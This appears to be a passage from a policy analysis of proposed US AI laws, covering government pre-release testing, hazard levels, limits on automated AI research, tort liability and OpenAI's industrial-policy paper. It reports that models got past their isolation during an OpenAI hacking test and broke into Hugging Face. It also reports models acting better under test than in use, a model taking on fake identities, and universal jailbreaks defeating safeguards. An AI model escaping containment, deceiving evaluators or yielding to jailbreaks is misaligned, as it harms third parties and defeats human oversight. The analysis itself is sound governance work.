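The testing would mainly produce evidence for Congress. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) states that its purpose is to supply the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" that federal oversight would need. The bill would also require the department to submit a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would summarise the test findings on models' potential as weapons, their ability to copy themselves, scheming and automated AI development, and would recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements.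 It would be due within 360 days, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a supportive analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. MIRI notes that the department could even consider nationalisation to prevent or manage superintelligence.

This order makes sense when nobody has agreed on a pass mark. If Congress had passed the bill on 29 September 2025, the day the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, testing would have had to begin by late December and legislators would have received the plan by 24 September 2026. They could have used nearly a year of compulsory test results to draft the December bills. But during that year, the bill would have given testers no power to keep a model off the market, even if they found a serious danger.

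The AI Safety Board bill instead set a 45-day period of access. The maximum in Trump's June order is 30 days, and developers can decline to take part. A fixed period lets a company plan its release, but lawmakers also have to decide what happens if the examiners don't finish in time. When Kelsey reviewed thalidomide, a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA took no action within 60 days, so to get more time she had to keep finding the application incomplete. Examiners of AI models would want a more direct way to extend a review.

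### Approval or veto

The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a model is released. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards and let the Commerce Secretary block any that seems unacceptably dangerous. The difference matters most when officials do nothing. A staff shortage would delay safe models if release requires a licence, but if the government only has a veto, dangerous models may be released because nobody has examined them properly.

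A licence therefore suits models whose failure would be catastrophic, and a veto those that are probably harmless. A law could use both by requiring approval for models above a high threshold and leaving officials a veto over the rest. In September, Senate negotiators were also considering a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

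Schiff's MONITOR Act would have private auditors do the testing rather than government officials. These are the same independent verification organisations that the FRONTIER Act relies on. If developers choose and pay them, both bills will have the same conflict of interest, but the stakes will be higher under the MONITOR Act because an auditor's findings would determine whether its client could sell a product. Assigning auditors at random would therefore be even more useful here than under the FRONTIER Act.

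Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argued that Congress should act because it had failed on social media and on foreign interference online by letting technology companies regulate themselves. He also praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that the law should require every AI company to have them.

### Examiners inside the company

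Testing a model just before its public release can be too late. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the Hugging Face break-in happened during the company's own cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The models then got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Requiring a licence for public release would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was not releasing anything.

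The SAFE AI Act covers this gap better because its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. But the incident occurred during a test, and a government evaluator who ran that test with the same weak barriers could cause the same accident. Government evaluators would need rules for their own work, such as requirements to use an isolated network and to check that isolation before anyone lowers a model's safeguards.

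The November framework would also put examiners inside companies. It cites federal supervision of large banks and nuclear power plants, and the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff from its contract management agency in weapons factories to watch the work as it happens. An examiner who attends meetings and reads test results every week can notice a rushed decision that would not appear in a final report. But examiners may come to see things as the company does, or hope to work for it. To prevent this, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one site. AI examiners would probably need to move sooner, because there are so few AI companies and they pay so well.

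The choice of department matters too. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has the classified knowledge and the secure buildings. Both December bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which has CAISI and its experience with AI models but also has the job of promoting American business. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. An AI regulator inside Commerce would need some protection from the rest of the department, such as a director the Secretary could not easily dismiss.

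### A hazard scale for models

The November framework proposes shared hazard levels for AI, which it says has "no common measuring stick". Standards experts, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels together, with required safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

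This approach is modeled on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that American health authorities use for laboratories. At biosafety level 1, scientists work on an open bench with microbes that seldom make healthy people ill. At level 4, they handle viruses such as Ebola in sealed rooms, and in many laboratories they wear suits with their own air supply. Officials set the required precautions according to how dangerous the organism is, so they don't have to decide whether a laboratory is "safe" in general.

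That approach would fix the main weakness of California's law, which lets each developer decide for itself when a model is dangerous. It would also let a harmless model through with few checks, however much computing power was used to train it. But a model can become more dangerous when someone gives it new tools or more time to work on a problem, whereas a virus keeps roughly the same properties from week to week. Officials would therefore have to grade a model together with the way people can use it, and review the grade after release. Six months is also very little time to agree on levels that researchers have not yet been able to define, particularly for loss of control, although officials could publish the nuclear and biological levels first.

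### Limits on the pace of development

The SAFE AI Act goes beyond testing finished models. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, it is the first bill in Congress to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. They report that evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI has strengthened the belief that companies are close to AI that can build its own successor, and that some people expect it as soon as summer 2027. If each generation of models can build the next in weeks, an approval system that takes 45 days per model will fall behind.

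The draft lets CAISI require developers to specify, and keep to, "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. A limit on capability growth might bar a company's models from improving by more than a set amount on agreed tests in three months. Such a limit addresses the danger directly but is hard to apply, because researchers have no settled measure of capability and a company learns a model's score only after building it. If the score exceeded the limit, the company could have to keep the finished model out of use until the next quarter.

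Inputs such as computing power are easier to measure, but limiting them controls progress less closely. If CAISI let a company increase its training compute by 50% a year, and the company's researchers found ways to get three times as much from each operation over the same year, its effective compute would grow 4.5-fold without breaking the limit. CAISI would have to tighten the limit as methods improved, and the company would know about the improvements before CAISI did.

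The other provision lets CAISI require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. If CAISI required a person to approve each large training run, for example, a company could not let a system design, train and launch its own successor.

The rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as "meaningful" approval. An engineer who approved 1,000 changes by an AI system in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each. The company could show a human signature on every change, even though nobody had understood most of them. A better rule might require approval of fewer, more important decisions and give the reviewer enough time and evidence to say no.

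These are powers, not fixed limits, so CAISI could decline to use them. A White House worried about the race with China might well prefer that. Common limits would not bind a Chinese laboratory, but they would ease the pressure that Alex Pascal blamed for unsafe decisions, because a company that slowed down would know that its American rivals had to do the same. Other legislators have proposed different remedies. Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act adds recursive self-improvement to the catastrophic risks it covers. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

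Hashim and colleagues think the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of it would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, the limits on pace would apply from July 2028, about a year after the earliest date some people give for recursive self-improvement.

There is a reasonable argument for delaying standards, but it does not apply to evaluators' access to companies. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules because it "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence", in which officials have to develop methods before they can impose the duties that depend on them. Evaluators could start work inside companies within weeks, learn how automated the research already is, and help to write the standards. The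 sponsors are still asking for comments on their draft, so they could bring this access forward.

### Whether the government has enough experts

Government testing requires people whom AI companies also want to hire, and the companies pay much more. But placing eight resident evaluators at each of ten frontier companies would take only 80 people, fewer than the technical staff Britain's AI Security Institute already employs. Some specialists in weapons and intelligence already work for the government, so it would not have to recruit them from AI companies. Microsoft says governments could build on methods the industry has already developed.

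Funding should not be an obstacle to government testing, because AI developers could pay for it through fees. Drug companies have paid the FDA fees since 1992, which let it hire more reviewers, and approvals became considerably faster. A similar fee would cost an AI developer little compared with a training run. The fees should go into a common fund and not depend on test results, so that examiners have no reason to please the companies being tested.

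The existing institutes have weak legal foundations. CAISI's role rests on the Commerce Department's decisions, so a hostile Secretary could shrink it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft bill preceding the FRONTIER Act would have written CAISI into law, with a director to oversee evaluations of American and competitors' systems. Britain's institute has the staff but relies on companies for access to their models. The ten gaps identified by the Commons committee also include the lack of statutory powers for model access, the lack of pre-release safety evidence, and the lack of power to stop a model.

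Even so, both institutes have found faults that developers missed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. Together, they could have let an attacker take control of that computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that government testers can improve a product, but OpenAI wanted their help. A company that feared being refused approval might be slower to explain how its system worked.

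### Dangerous abilities that tests miss

A test can more easily show that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one, because the testers may not have asked in the right way or given the model the right tools. After release, users will have months to find what the testers missed. A model might also behave better in a test than in use if it can tell the two apart, and some newer models are harder to check for this. Irwin reported that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than OpenAI's earlier models but harder to monitor.

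Testing is still useful despite this weakness, but approval should not be taken to mean that a model is safe. Suppose that 5% of the models submitted to a regulator are dangerous, and that its tests catch 80% of those and never fail a safe model. The tests would remove most of the risk, but about 1% of the approved models would still be dangerous, which is far too many when the danger is a catastrophe.

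British testing also shows why the standard is hard to choose. The AI Security Institute said in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in every system it had tested. A rule that no such technique may exist would have stopped all of those models. But the effort required had risen sharply. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. A standard based on the time and skill an attacker needs would take that progress into account, but officials would still have to decide how much of each to require.

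Testers have found worrying behavior in models as well as weak safeguards. In 2026, as Irwin noted, the institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken on "multiple fake identities". Such findings are the best reason to give official testers early access to models. They do not show how much the testers missed, so a regulator should pair approval with monitoring after release and a duty to report new dangers.

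### The cost of delay

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objected that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and a companion bill on liability would set back American AI and the economy. Delaying a release does have a cost. If a new model would give the public $10 million in benefits a day, a 45-day delay would cost $450 million.

Whether the delay is worth its cost depends on the danger. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the tests had a 50% chance of catching the problem, testing would prevent an expected loss of $500 million, just over the cost of waiting. If the chance of damage were one in two thousand, the expected saving would be only $250 million, less than the delay would cost. So the case for compulsory waiting is good only for the few models that might plausibly cause a catastrophe.

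Regulators can also shorten the wait by having evaluators inside a company test early versions while its engineers are still working, leaving only a final check for the end. By comparison, the FDA's usual target for reviewing a new drug is about ten months.

The SAFE AI Act also covers internal use, so it could slow research as well as sales. A laboratory may produce many versions of a model before it sells one, and its researchers use some of them in their daily work. Requiring a full evaluation of each version would delay that work. The sponsors may welcome the delay for models that could automate AI research. For other models, the rules need to define when a new version is different enough to be evaluated again.

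### Protection for incumbents

OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS, and critics have suspected since then that licensing would serve the largest companies. Big companies still speak favorably of regulation. Schiff wrote that he was glad they were "clamoring" for it, Microsoft wants mandatory testing, and OpenAI supports stronger public institutions for testing models before deployment.

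The economic argument is that approval has a fixed cost, which takes up a larger share of a small firm's spending. If each application took $10 million in staff time and secure facilities, that would be less than 0.1% of the $15 billion AI budget of Cedar, the hypothetical giant, but more than 3% of the $300 million Alder spent to train its only frontier model. Investors may also hesitate to fund a start-up if an official could refuse to approve its only product.

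Exempting small developers would solve this but leave a gap, since a cheap model can be dangerous too. It would be better for the government to pay for testing smaller companies' models, and to test only those that seem likely to reach a high hazard level. The few companies that can afford to train the largest models can also afford the examination, and for them the approval process would be a minor barrier to entry compared with the price of the computers.

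Official discretion is a more serious form of the problem. A vague standard favours companies with good lawyers and friends in government, and an administration could use it to punish a developer it disliked by ruling that developer's model unsafe. Companies that help write the standards can also favour methods they already use. Microsoft wants governments to draw on "standards and practices already emerging across industry" while keeping authority over the requirements, and most of those practices come from established companies. Published standards, written reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal would reduce the danger. Jacobs' office promises "due process" under the SAFE AI Act, and the details will matter a great deal to small developers.

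Even without a licensing system, officials can favour some companies over others. The administration used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market without a public safety standard. Microsoft may have this in mind when it asks for mandatory testing "under the rule of law". Developers could find a licensing system with clear criteria easier to work under than the present arrangement.

### Open-weight and foreign models

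American officials cannot require a Chinese laboratory to get their approval before releasing a model. They can bar American companies from selling or hosting the model, but once its weights are on the internet, a criminal can still download them.

Governments can still test a model after its release. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, which it could run without the company's cooperation because the weights were public. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Businesses can use such results to decide which models to avoid, and defenders can use them to prepare for misuse, although testing cannot remove a model from circulation.

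When an American developer plans to publish a model's weights, an approval requirement can work only if it applies before publication. If officials refuse and a foreign laboratory publishes an equally capable model six months later, the refusal will have delayed public access to that capability by six months. The value of the delay depends on how the government uses it. Software companies could use the time to repair the flaws the model had found, but six months would be a short time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

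## Liability for the harm a model causes

Auditors and government testers have to judge whether a model is safe before it does any damage. Liability law leaves that judgement to the developer and makes it pay if the judgement was wrong. A developer knows more about its models than any official does. If it expects to pay for the harm they cause, it has a reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent that harm, without a regulator prescribing how. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls liability a direct financial incentive to identify risks and test for them before release. Courts also don't need a compute threshold, because they start from the injury rather than the size of the training run.

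Supporters of liability disagree about how much it can do alone. In 2024 Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law, under which people sue for injuries, should mostly be a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrived. Gabriel Weil, the Touro University law professor who criticised the FRONTIER Act's auditing scheme, replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them.

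### What existing law covers

Most American tort law is state law, and it already applies to AI companies. To prove negligence, a victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and injured them as a result. Under a well-known test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

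Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives two examples, in which a neighbour's pet tiger bites off someone's hand and rubble from blasting hits a passer-by. The tiger's owner and the blaster must pay even if they were careful, because the law treats keeping a tiger and blasting as abnormally dangerous. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat frontier AI development the same way.

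Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had become attached to a chatbot, and the court let her product claim proceed. The parties later settled without a verdict. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that product liability fits chatbots awkwardly because a chatbot can change after its launch and several companies may have helped build and supply it.

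Existing law has a larger gap where a model acts on its own, as in the 2026 break-ins that the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, and a developer that never meant its model to attack anyone can say it had none. The victim could still sue for negligence, but American courts often refuse to compensate people for purely financial losses if they had no prior relationship with the defendant. A company that spent a month checking its servers after a break-in might therefore recover little, even if the developer had plainly been careless.

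### When the developer cannot pay

Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and extra safeguards costing $400,000 would cut the chance to 1 in 2,000. The expected loss would fall from $1 million to $500,000. That reduction is larger than the cost of the safeguards, so they are worth buying, and a developer that expected to pay for the whole loss would buy them.

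A firm that can pay only $300 million would not buy the safeguards. It can lose no more than it has, whatever a court awards, so the safeguards would reduce its expected loss by only $150,000. It would rationally keep the $400,000 they cost and leave the rest of the risk with the public. In this example, buying the safeguards is in a firm's own financial interest only if it has more than $800 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which Steven Shavell analysed in 1986.

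The richest laboratories could pay $1 billion without much trouble, but no company could pay for a pandemic that cost $10 trillion. A high valuation would not help much, since investors would probably sell their shares in the company as soon as they learned it was responsible.

Compulsory insurance is the most familiar remedy. If the firm in the example had to insure itself for the full $1 billion, a fair premium would be $1 million without the safeguards and $500,000 with them, so buying the safeguards would become profitable. But the insurer must be able to check that the safeguards exist and work, or it will charge firms the same premium with or without them. Weil has proposed coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a notice for his talk (Harvard College, 2026). American law has required nuclear plant operators to carry insurance since 1957, but it also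 capped their liability because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Insurers would be just as reluctant to cover an engineered pandemic.

A minimum-assets rule would instead bar firms from developing frontier models unless they could pay for a certain amount of harm. It is simpler because nobody has to estimate an insurance premium, but it would force a careful start-up with $300 million to stop work while letting a careless, much richer company continue. The law would also have to require firms to keep the money available, or a company could meet the requirement and then pay the money out to shareholders.

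In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes a way to hold developers liable for the risk of harm too large to insure or compensate. Courts would award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's own loss) in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. If one kind of containment failure usually causes $10 million in harm, but one time in 1,000 causes a catastrophe with $1 trillion in harm for which no one could collect, each ordinary failure would carry an extra $1 billion in damages. The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk through these smaller cases, before a catastrophe could put it out of business or close the courts.

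Current law would not allow this. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, which would limit them to less than $100 million in this case. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* names these limits and the need to prove negligence as the two main shortcomings of current law. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is a harder problem than the legal limit, because juries would have to choose such a number from conflicting expert testimony, and a small change in it could raise or lower the damages by hundreds of millions of dollars. A firm with $300 million could not pay the $1 billion, so the proposal suits large developers best.

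The damages might also lead companies to prevent small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. For example, a developer could block its agents from every hospital's network without making them any less likely to break out of a test. Weil acknowledges this danger and would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. That principle is right, but it requires the court to make another difficult estimate.

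### Proposals in Congress

Senate leaders took up the idea of a duty of care in September 2026. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would require companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. It was unclear what "reasonable" would mean.

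The bill's duty would have been closer to regulation than to ordinary tort law, because an official would have enforced it before anyone was hurt. It would have improved on California's law in one respect, since a company could not have satisfied it just by following a weak plan of its own. But the bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. If that had extended to state tort law, victims could have lost claims they already had. Stan noted in mid-September that no text had been published, and the talks later collapsed.

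Other members of Congress want to help victims sue. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would treat AI systems as products and let federal and state attorneys general and private individuals sue their developers, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. On 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, Law360 reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A week later Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by AI agents. Wu (2026) first reported the draft in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

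The SAFE AI Act would address the gap in existing hacking law by making developers liable for their models' unintended acts against third parties. How much it adds will depend on what a victim has to prove. If victims don't have to prove negligence, Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI's agents broke in and what the break-in cost. If they do, the main benefit would be to remove arguments about intent. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the bill would also impose civil penalties, but those punish a company without compensating anyone.

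The White House prefers narrower liability. According to The Fulcrum, it holds that developers should not be liable for a third party's misuse of their tools and that Congress should avoid open-ended rules that invite excessive lawsuits. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, is less protective of developers. It would put a duty to prevent foreseeable harm on both developers and the businesses that deploy their models, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

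The case for protecting developers from liability for misuse is stronger for ordinary crimes than for catastrophic ones. A fraudster's request can look innocent. But a developer can test whether its model gives expert help with a biological weapon, and is often better placed than anyone else to prevent the model from giving it.

### Proof, delay and open weights

Many claims may fail because victims cannot prove causation. Suppose that terrorists attempting a certain kind of attack would succeed 20% of the time without a model and 30% of the time with one. The model would account for a third of the successful attacks. But courts normally require each victim to show that the model more likely than not made the difference, and a one-in-three chance is not enough. The developer would therefore win every case, even though its model had caused a third of the harm. Courts could instead make the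 developer pay a third of each victim's losses, which would considerably change the usual rule.

Victims also have difficulty getting evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns for controls on advanced AI, argues that victims can't prove how a company designed and tested its model because the company holds the records. A court can order the company to produce them, but only after the victim has found enough evidence to avoid dismissal. The group's template for state legislation would therefore impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. Victims would no longer have to prove that the developer was careless, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. Causation is easier to prove for rogue agents, since the developer's logs may record exactly what they did.

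From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply the revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove that a product was defective or that it caused the harm, the victim can instead show that this is likely, and a judge can then presume it. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so it would not help a business hacked by an AI agent.

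Another objection is that damages come too late for a catastrophe. They would come too late to compensate anyone, but the prospect of damages can still deter people beforehand if they expect to be around to pay. Rozen reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon said, when he resigned from Anthropic in September, that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Someone who keeps building AI despite that belief is unlikely to stop for fear of a lawsuit. Liability is therefore much more useful against a $1 billion cyberattack than against human extinction, and Weil's punitive damages would help deter extinction risks only if smaller accidents came first.

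Developers of open-weight models have the strongest objection to strict liability, because they can neither monitor how people use a published model nor correct it. They could have to pay for harm caused by a stranger's modifications years later, and some would stop publishing. That may be the right result for a model that could help cause a pandemic, but it would be a loss for most models. Researchers and small businesses get much of the benefit of an open-weight model and its developer gets little, so the developer might not find the legal risk worth taking even for a model that did far more good than harm. Confining strict liability to catastrophic harm would protect most releases. The Future of Life Institute's bill also sets a five-year period of liability for open-weight releases, which at least gives insurers a definite period to price. American courts would still struggle to make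 a foreign laboratory pay.

Strict liability could also burden the wrong company. A large developer can use its contracts to make a start-up that builds on its model responsible for any claims, even though the start-up cannot inspect or repair the model. The Future of Life Institute's alternative bill, based on product liability, would void such terms. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had substantially altered the model in an unforeseeable way.

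### A shield for developers that follow a safety plan

Some legislators would reduce liability in exchange for good conduct. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, for example, offered developers protection if they published details of how they trained and specified their models, as VentureBeat (2025) reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls ordinary liability a "stick" and immunity a "carrot", which a company earns by accepting outside audits or disclosing its practices. Companies that fear lawsuits may avoid writing down what they know about a danger, and immunity could make them more candid.

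The proposal most generous to developers came before the Illinois legislature in February 2026. SB 3444, which OpenAI backed, would have protected a developer from liability if its model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did at least $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have had to publish a safety plan and a report on the model.

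The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* required very little of developers. A developer had to follow its plan only until the model's release, and needed no new documents for a model that it did not expect to be materially riskier than one it had already evaluated. A developer with a plan could also qualify for immunity by agreeing to the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI had already signed. Because of the Act's injury threshold, a careless developer could have been liable for an accident that injured 99 people but immune if it injured 100.

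OpenAI said that the bill would reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent is not the usual standard for highly dangerous activities and would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Capitol Fax, *It's just a bill*, 2026). The poll question apparently did not mention the conditions for the exemption, but most respondents would probably still have opposed it if it had.

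Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which required public safety and child protection plans and a system for reporting incidents. Cutinello reported that the bill would cover chatbot developers with at least $25 million in annual revenue and frontier developers with at least $500 million. Its liability rule concerned cases where a model had injured or severely distressed a child. The two companies therefore disagreed more about whether to remove existing liability for catastrophes than about whether to expand it.

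SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's record of the bill (2026). Legislators instead passed SB 315, which includes annual audits, and the Daily Herald reported that both companies supported it.

A complete shield removes the incentive that makes liability attractive. If the developer in the earlier example could earn immunity by publishing a plan that cost it $50,000, it would not buy the $400,000 safeguards, because they would save it no money. It would also have no financial reason to act on a danger that its plan did not cover, even if its engineers knew about it.

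A partial shield is easier to defend. Courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of reasonable care, but let a victim show that a careful company would have done more. Connecticut's pilot scheme for IVOs works roughly this way. Stronger protection makes sense only where someone independent has examined the product. In 2008 the Supreme Court barred many lawsuits over medical devices that had passed the FDA's full safety review, and a year later it let a patient sue over a drug even though the FDA had approved its label. A developer whose model had passed a demanding government examination could reasonably ask for some protection against lawsuits over the risks the examiners had considered, but a developer that had only published its own plan would have a much weaker case for protection.

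## Industrial policy and public ownership

Audits, safety tests and lawsuits leave AI development, and most of the profit from it, in private hands. Supporters of a larger public role want the government to build AI systems, pay for the infrastructure behind them, or own part of the companies. Economists call such government efforts to steer or support an industry "industrial policy."

Much of the case for public ownership concerns who would gain from AI. If AI takes over work that people now do for wages, more of the country's income will go to the owners of AI companies, and most Americans own few shares. The richest tenth own 93% of all equities, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Falling wages would also reduce federal revenue, about a third of which comes from payroll taxes. In July 2026 about 200 economists and computer scientists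 warned that AI, though it could raise living standards, could also displace workers on a large scale (Schena 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). A public shareholding would act partly as insurance, since it would pay most if AI companies became very profitable, which is also when workers would be most likely to lose out.

Another argument for a government building its own frontier systems is that it would gain expertise. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* that companies had more than 1,000 times as much computing power as universities, and that no university could build a frontier system. A government without such systems has to take much of what developers say on trust. If it built its own, it would employ people who could check companies' claims, and it could fund safety research that no company expects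 to profit from.

### OpenAI's industrial policy paper

OpenAI published the most widely discussed plan, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, on 6 April 2026, and would itself receive some of the support the plan proposes. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* argued that incremental changes would not be enough to prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest humans. The ideas in the company's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, range from a "right to AI" to shorter working hours. The table covers the proposals that would most change the government's role.

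| Proposal | Who would act | Who would pay | What OpenAI commits to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Policymakers and AI companies together | Left for them to decide | No shares or money |
| Tax changes | Legislators | Investors, companies and perhaps firms that automate jobs | No rate or sum |
| Automatic safety nets | Government | Not stated, but presumably taxpayers | No contribution |
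| Grid expansion | Government and private partners | Taxpayers in part, through credits, subsidies or equity stakes | Nothing new, though it had already pledged to cover its own sites' energy costs |
| Containment plans | Presumably governments and developers | Not stated | No plan of its own |
| Audits of the most capable models | Standards bodies and outside auditors | Not stated | No audit before the law requires one |
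| Incident and near-miss reports | Developers report to authorities | Not stated | No reports before a system exists |

The wealth fund would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI did not decide where the money would come from, whereas existing funds usually have a source fixed in law. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a critical newsletter essay, points out that Alaska's constitution dedicates 25% of mineral royalties to its fund and that Norway taxes oil at about 78%.

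Altman had earlier made a more specific proposal, to tax large companies each year at 2.5% of their market value, payable in shares. If a company issued new shares to pay this tax and the fund never sold any, the public would own about 22% of the company after ten years and more than half after 28.

OpenAI suggested raising taxes on corporate income and the largest capital gains, and exploring taxes on automated labour. A tax on automated labour would be hard to apply, because officials would have to work out how many jobs a piece of software had replaced. A higher corporate tax avoids that problem, but it also applies to profits unrelated to AI.

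Under the safety-net proposal, extra support would start automatically when measures of disruption passed a threshold, and shrink as conditions improved. OpenAI left the measures and thresholds open. The support might include cash, training vouchers and wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay a worker loses by moving to a worse job. The United States has a small programme like this, Extended Benefits, which adds up to 20 weeks of unemployment payments when a state's jobless rate rises far enough. But AI could eliminate whole occupations without raising that rate much. If 300,000 translators and illustrators lost their work in a labour force of 170 million, national unemployment would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. A useful trigger would therefore have to track particular occupations.

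OpenAI's commercial interest is clearest in the proposal on electricity. Its Stargate data centres involve $500 billion in planned investment and nearly 10 gigawatts of capacity, so it would benefit from public help in financing power lines. The paper also proposes that data centres "pay their own way" so that households don't subsidise them. OpenAI had made a similar promise about Stargate in January, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026).

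These two positions are only partly consistent, because a data centre could pay for every grid upgrade it needed and still borrow more cheaply at taxpayers' expense. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) proposes replacing such pledges with a rule requiring utilities to charge large users for the grid expansion they cause.

The safety proposals are brief but substantive. Requiring reports of near misses would go further than California's law, which mostly requires reports only after someone has been hurt. OpenAI also accepted that a few highly capable models might need audits before and after release. Its containment "playbooks" would set out in advance how governments and companies should respond to a dangerous or uncontrolled model. A good playbook would name who can cut off a model's computing power and who warns the organisations it might attack. OpenAI could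 have drafted one with its cloud providers without waiting for a government.

OpenAI promised to pay for discussion of its ideas through research grants of up to $100,000, up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and a workshop in Washington. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* reports that the company has $25 billion in annualised revenue, which is about $100,000 every two minutes. By 9 June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses, closed the inbox and begun reviewing possible grant recipients. Its update did not describe the responses or announce any change to the proposals.

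### Marketing, doublespeak and entanglement

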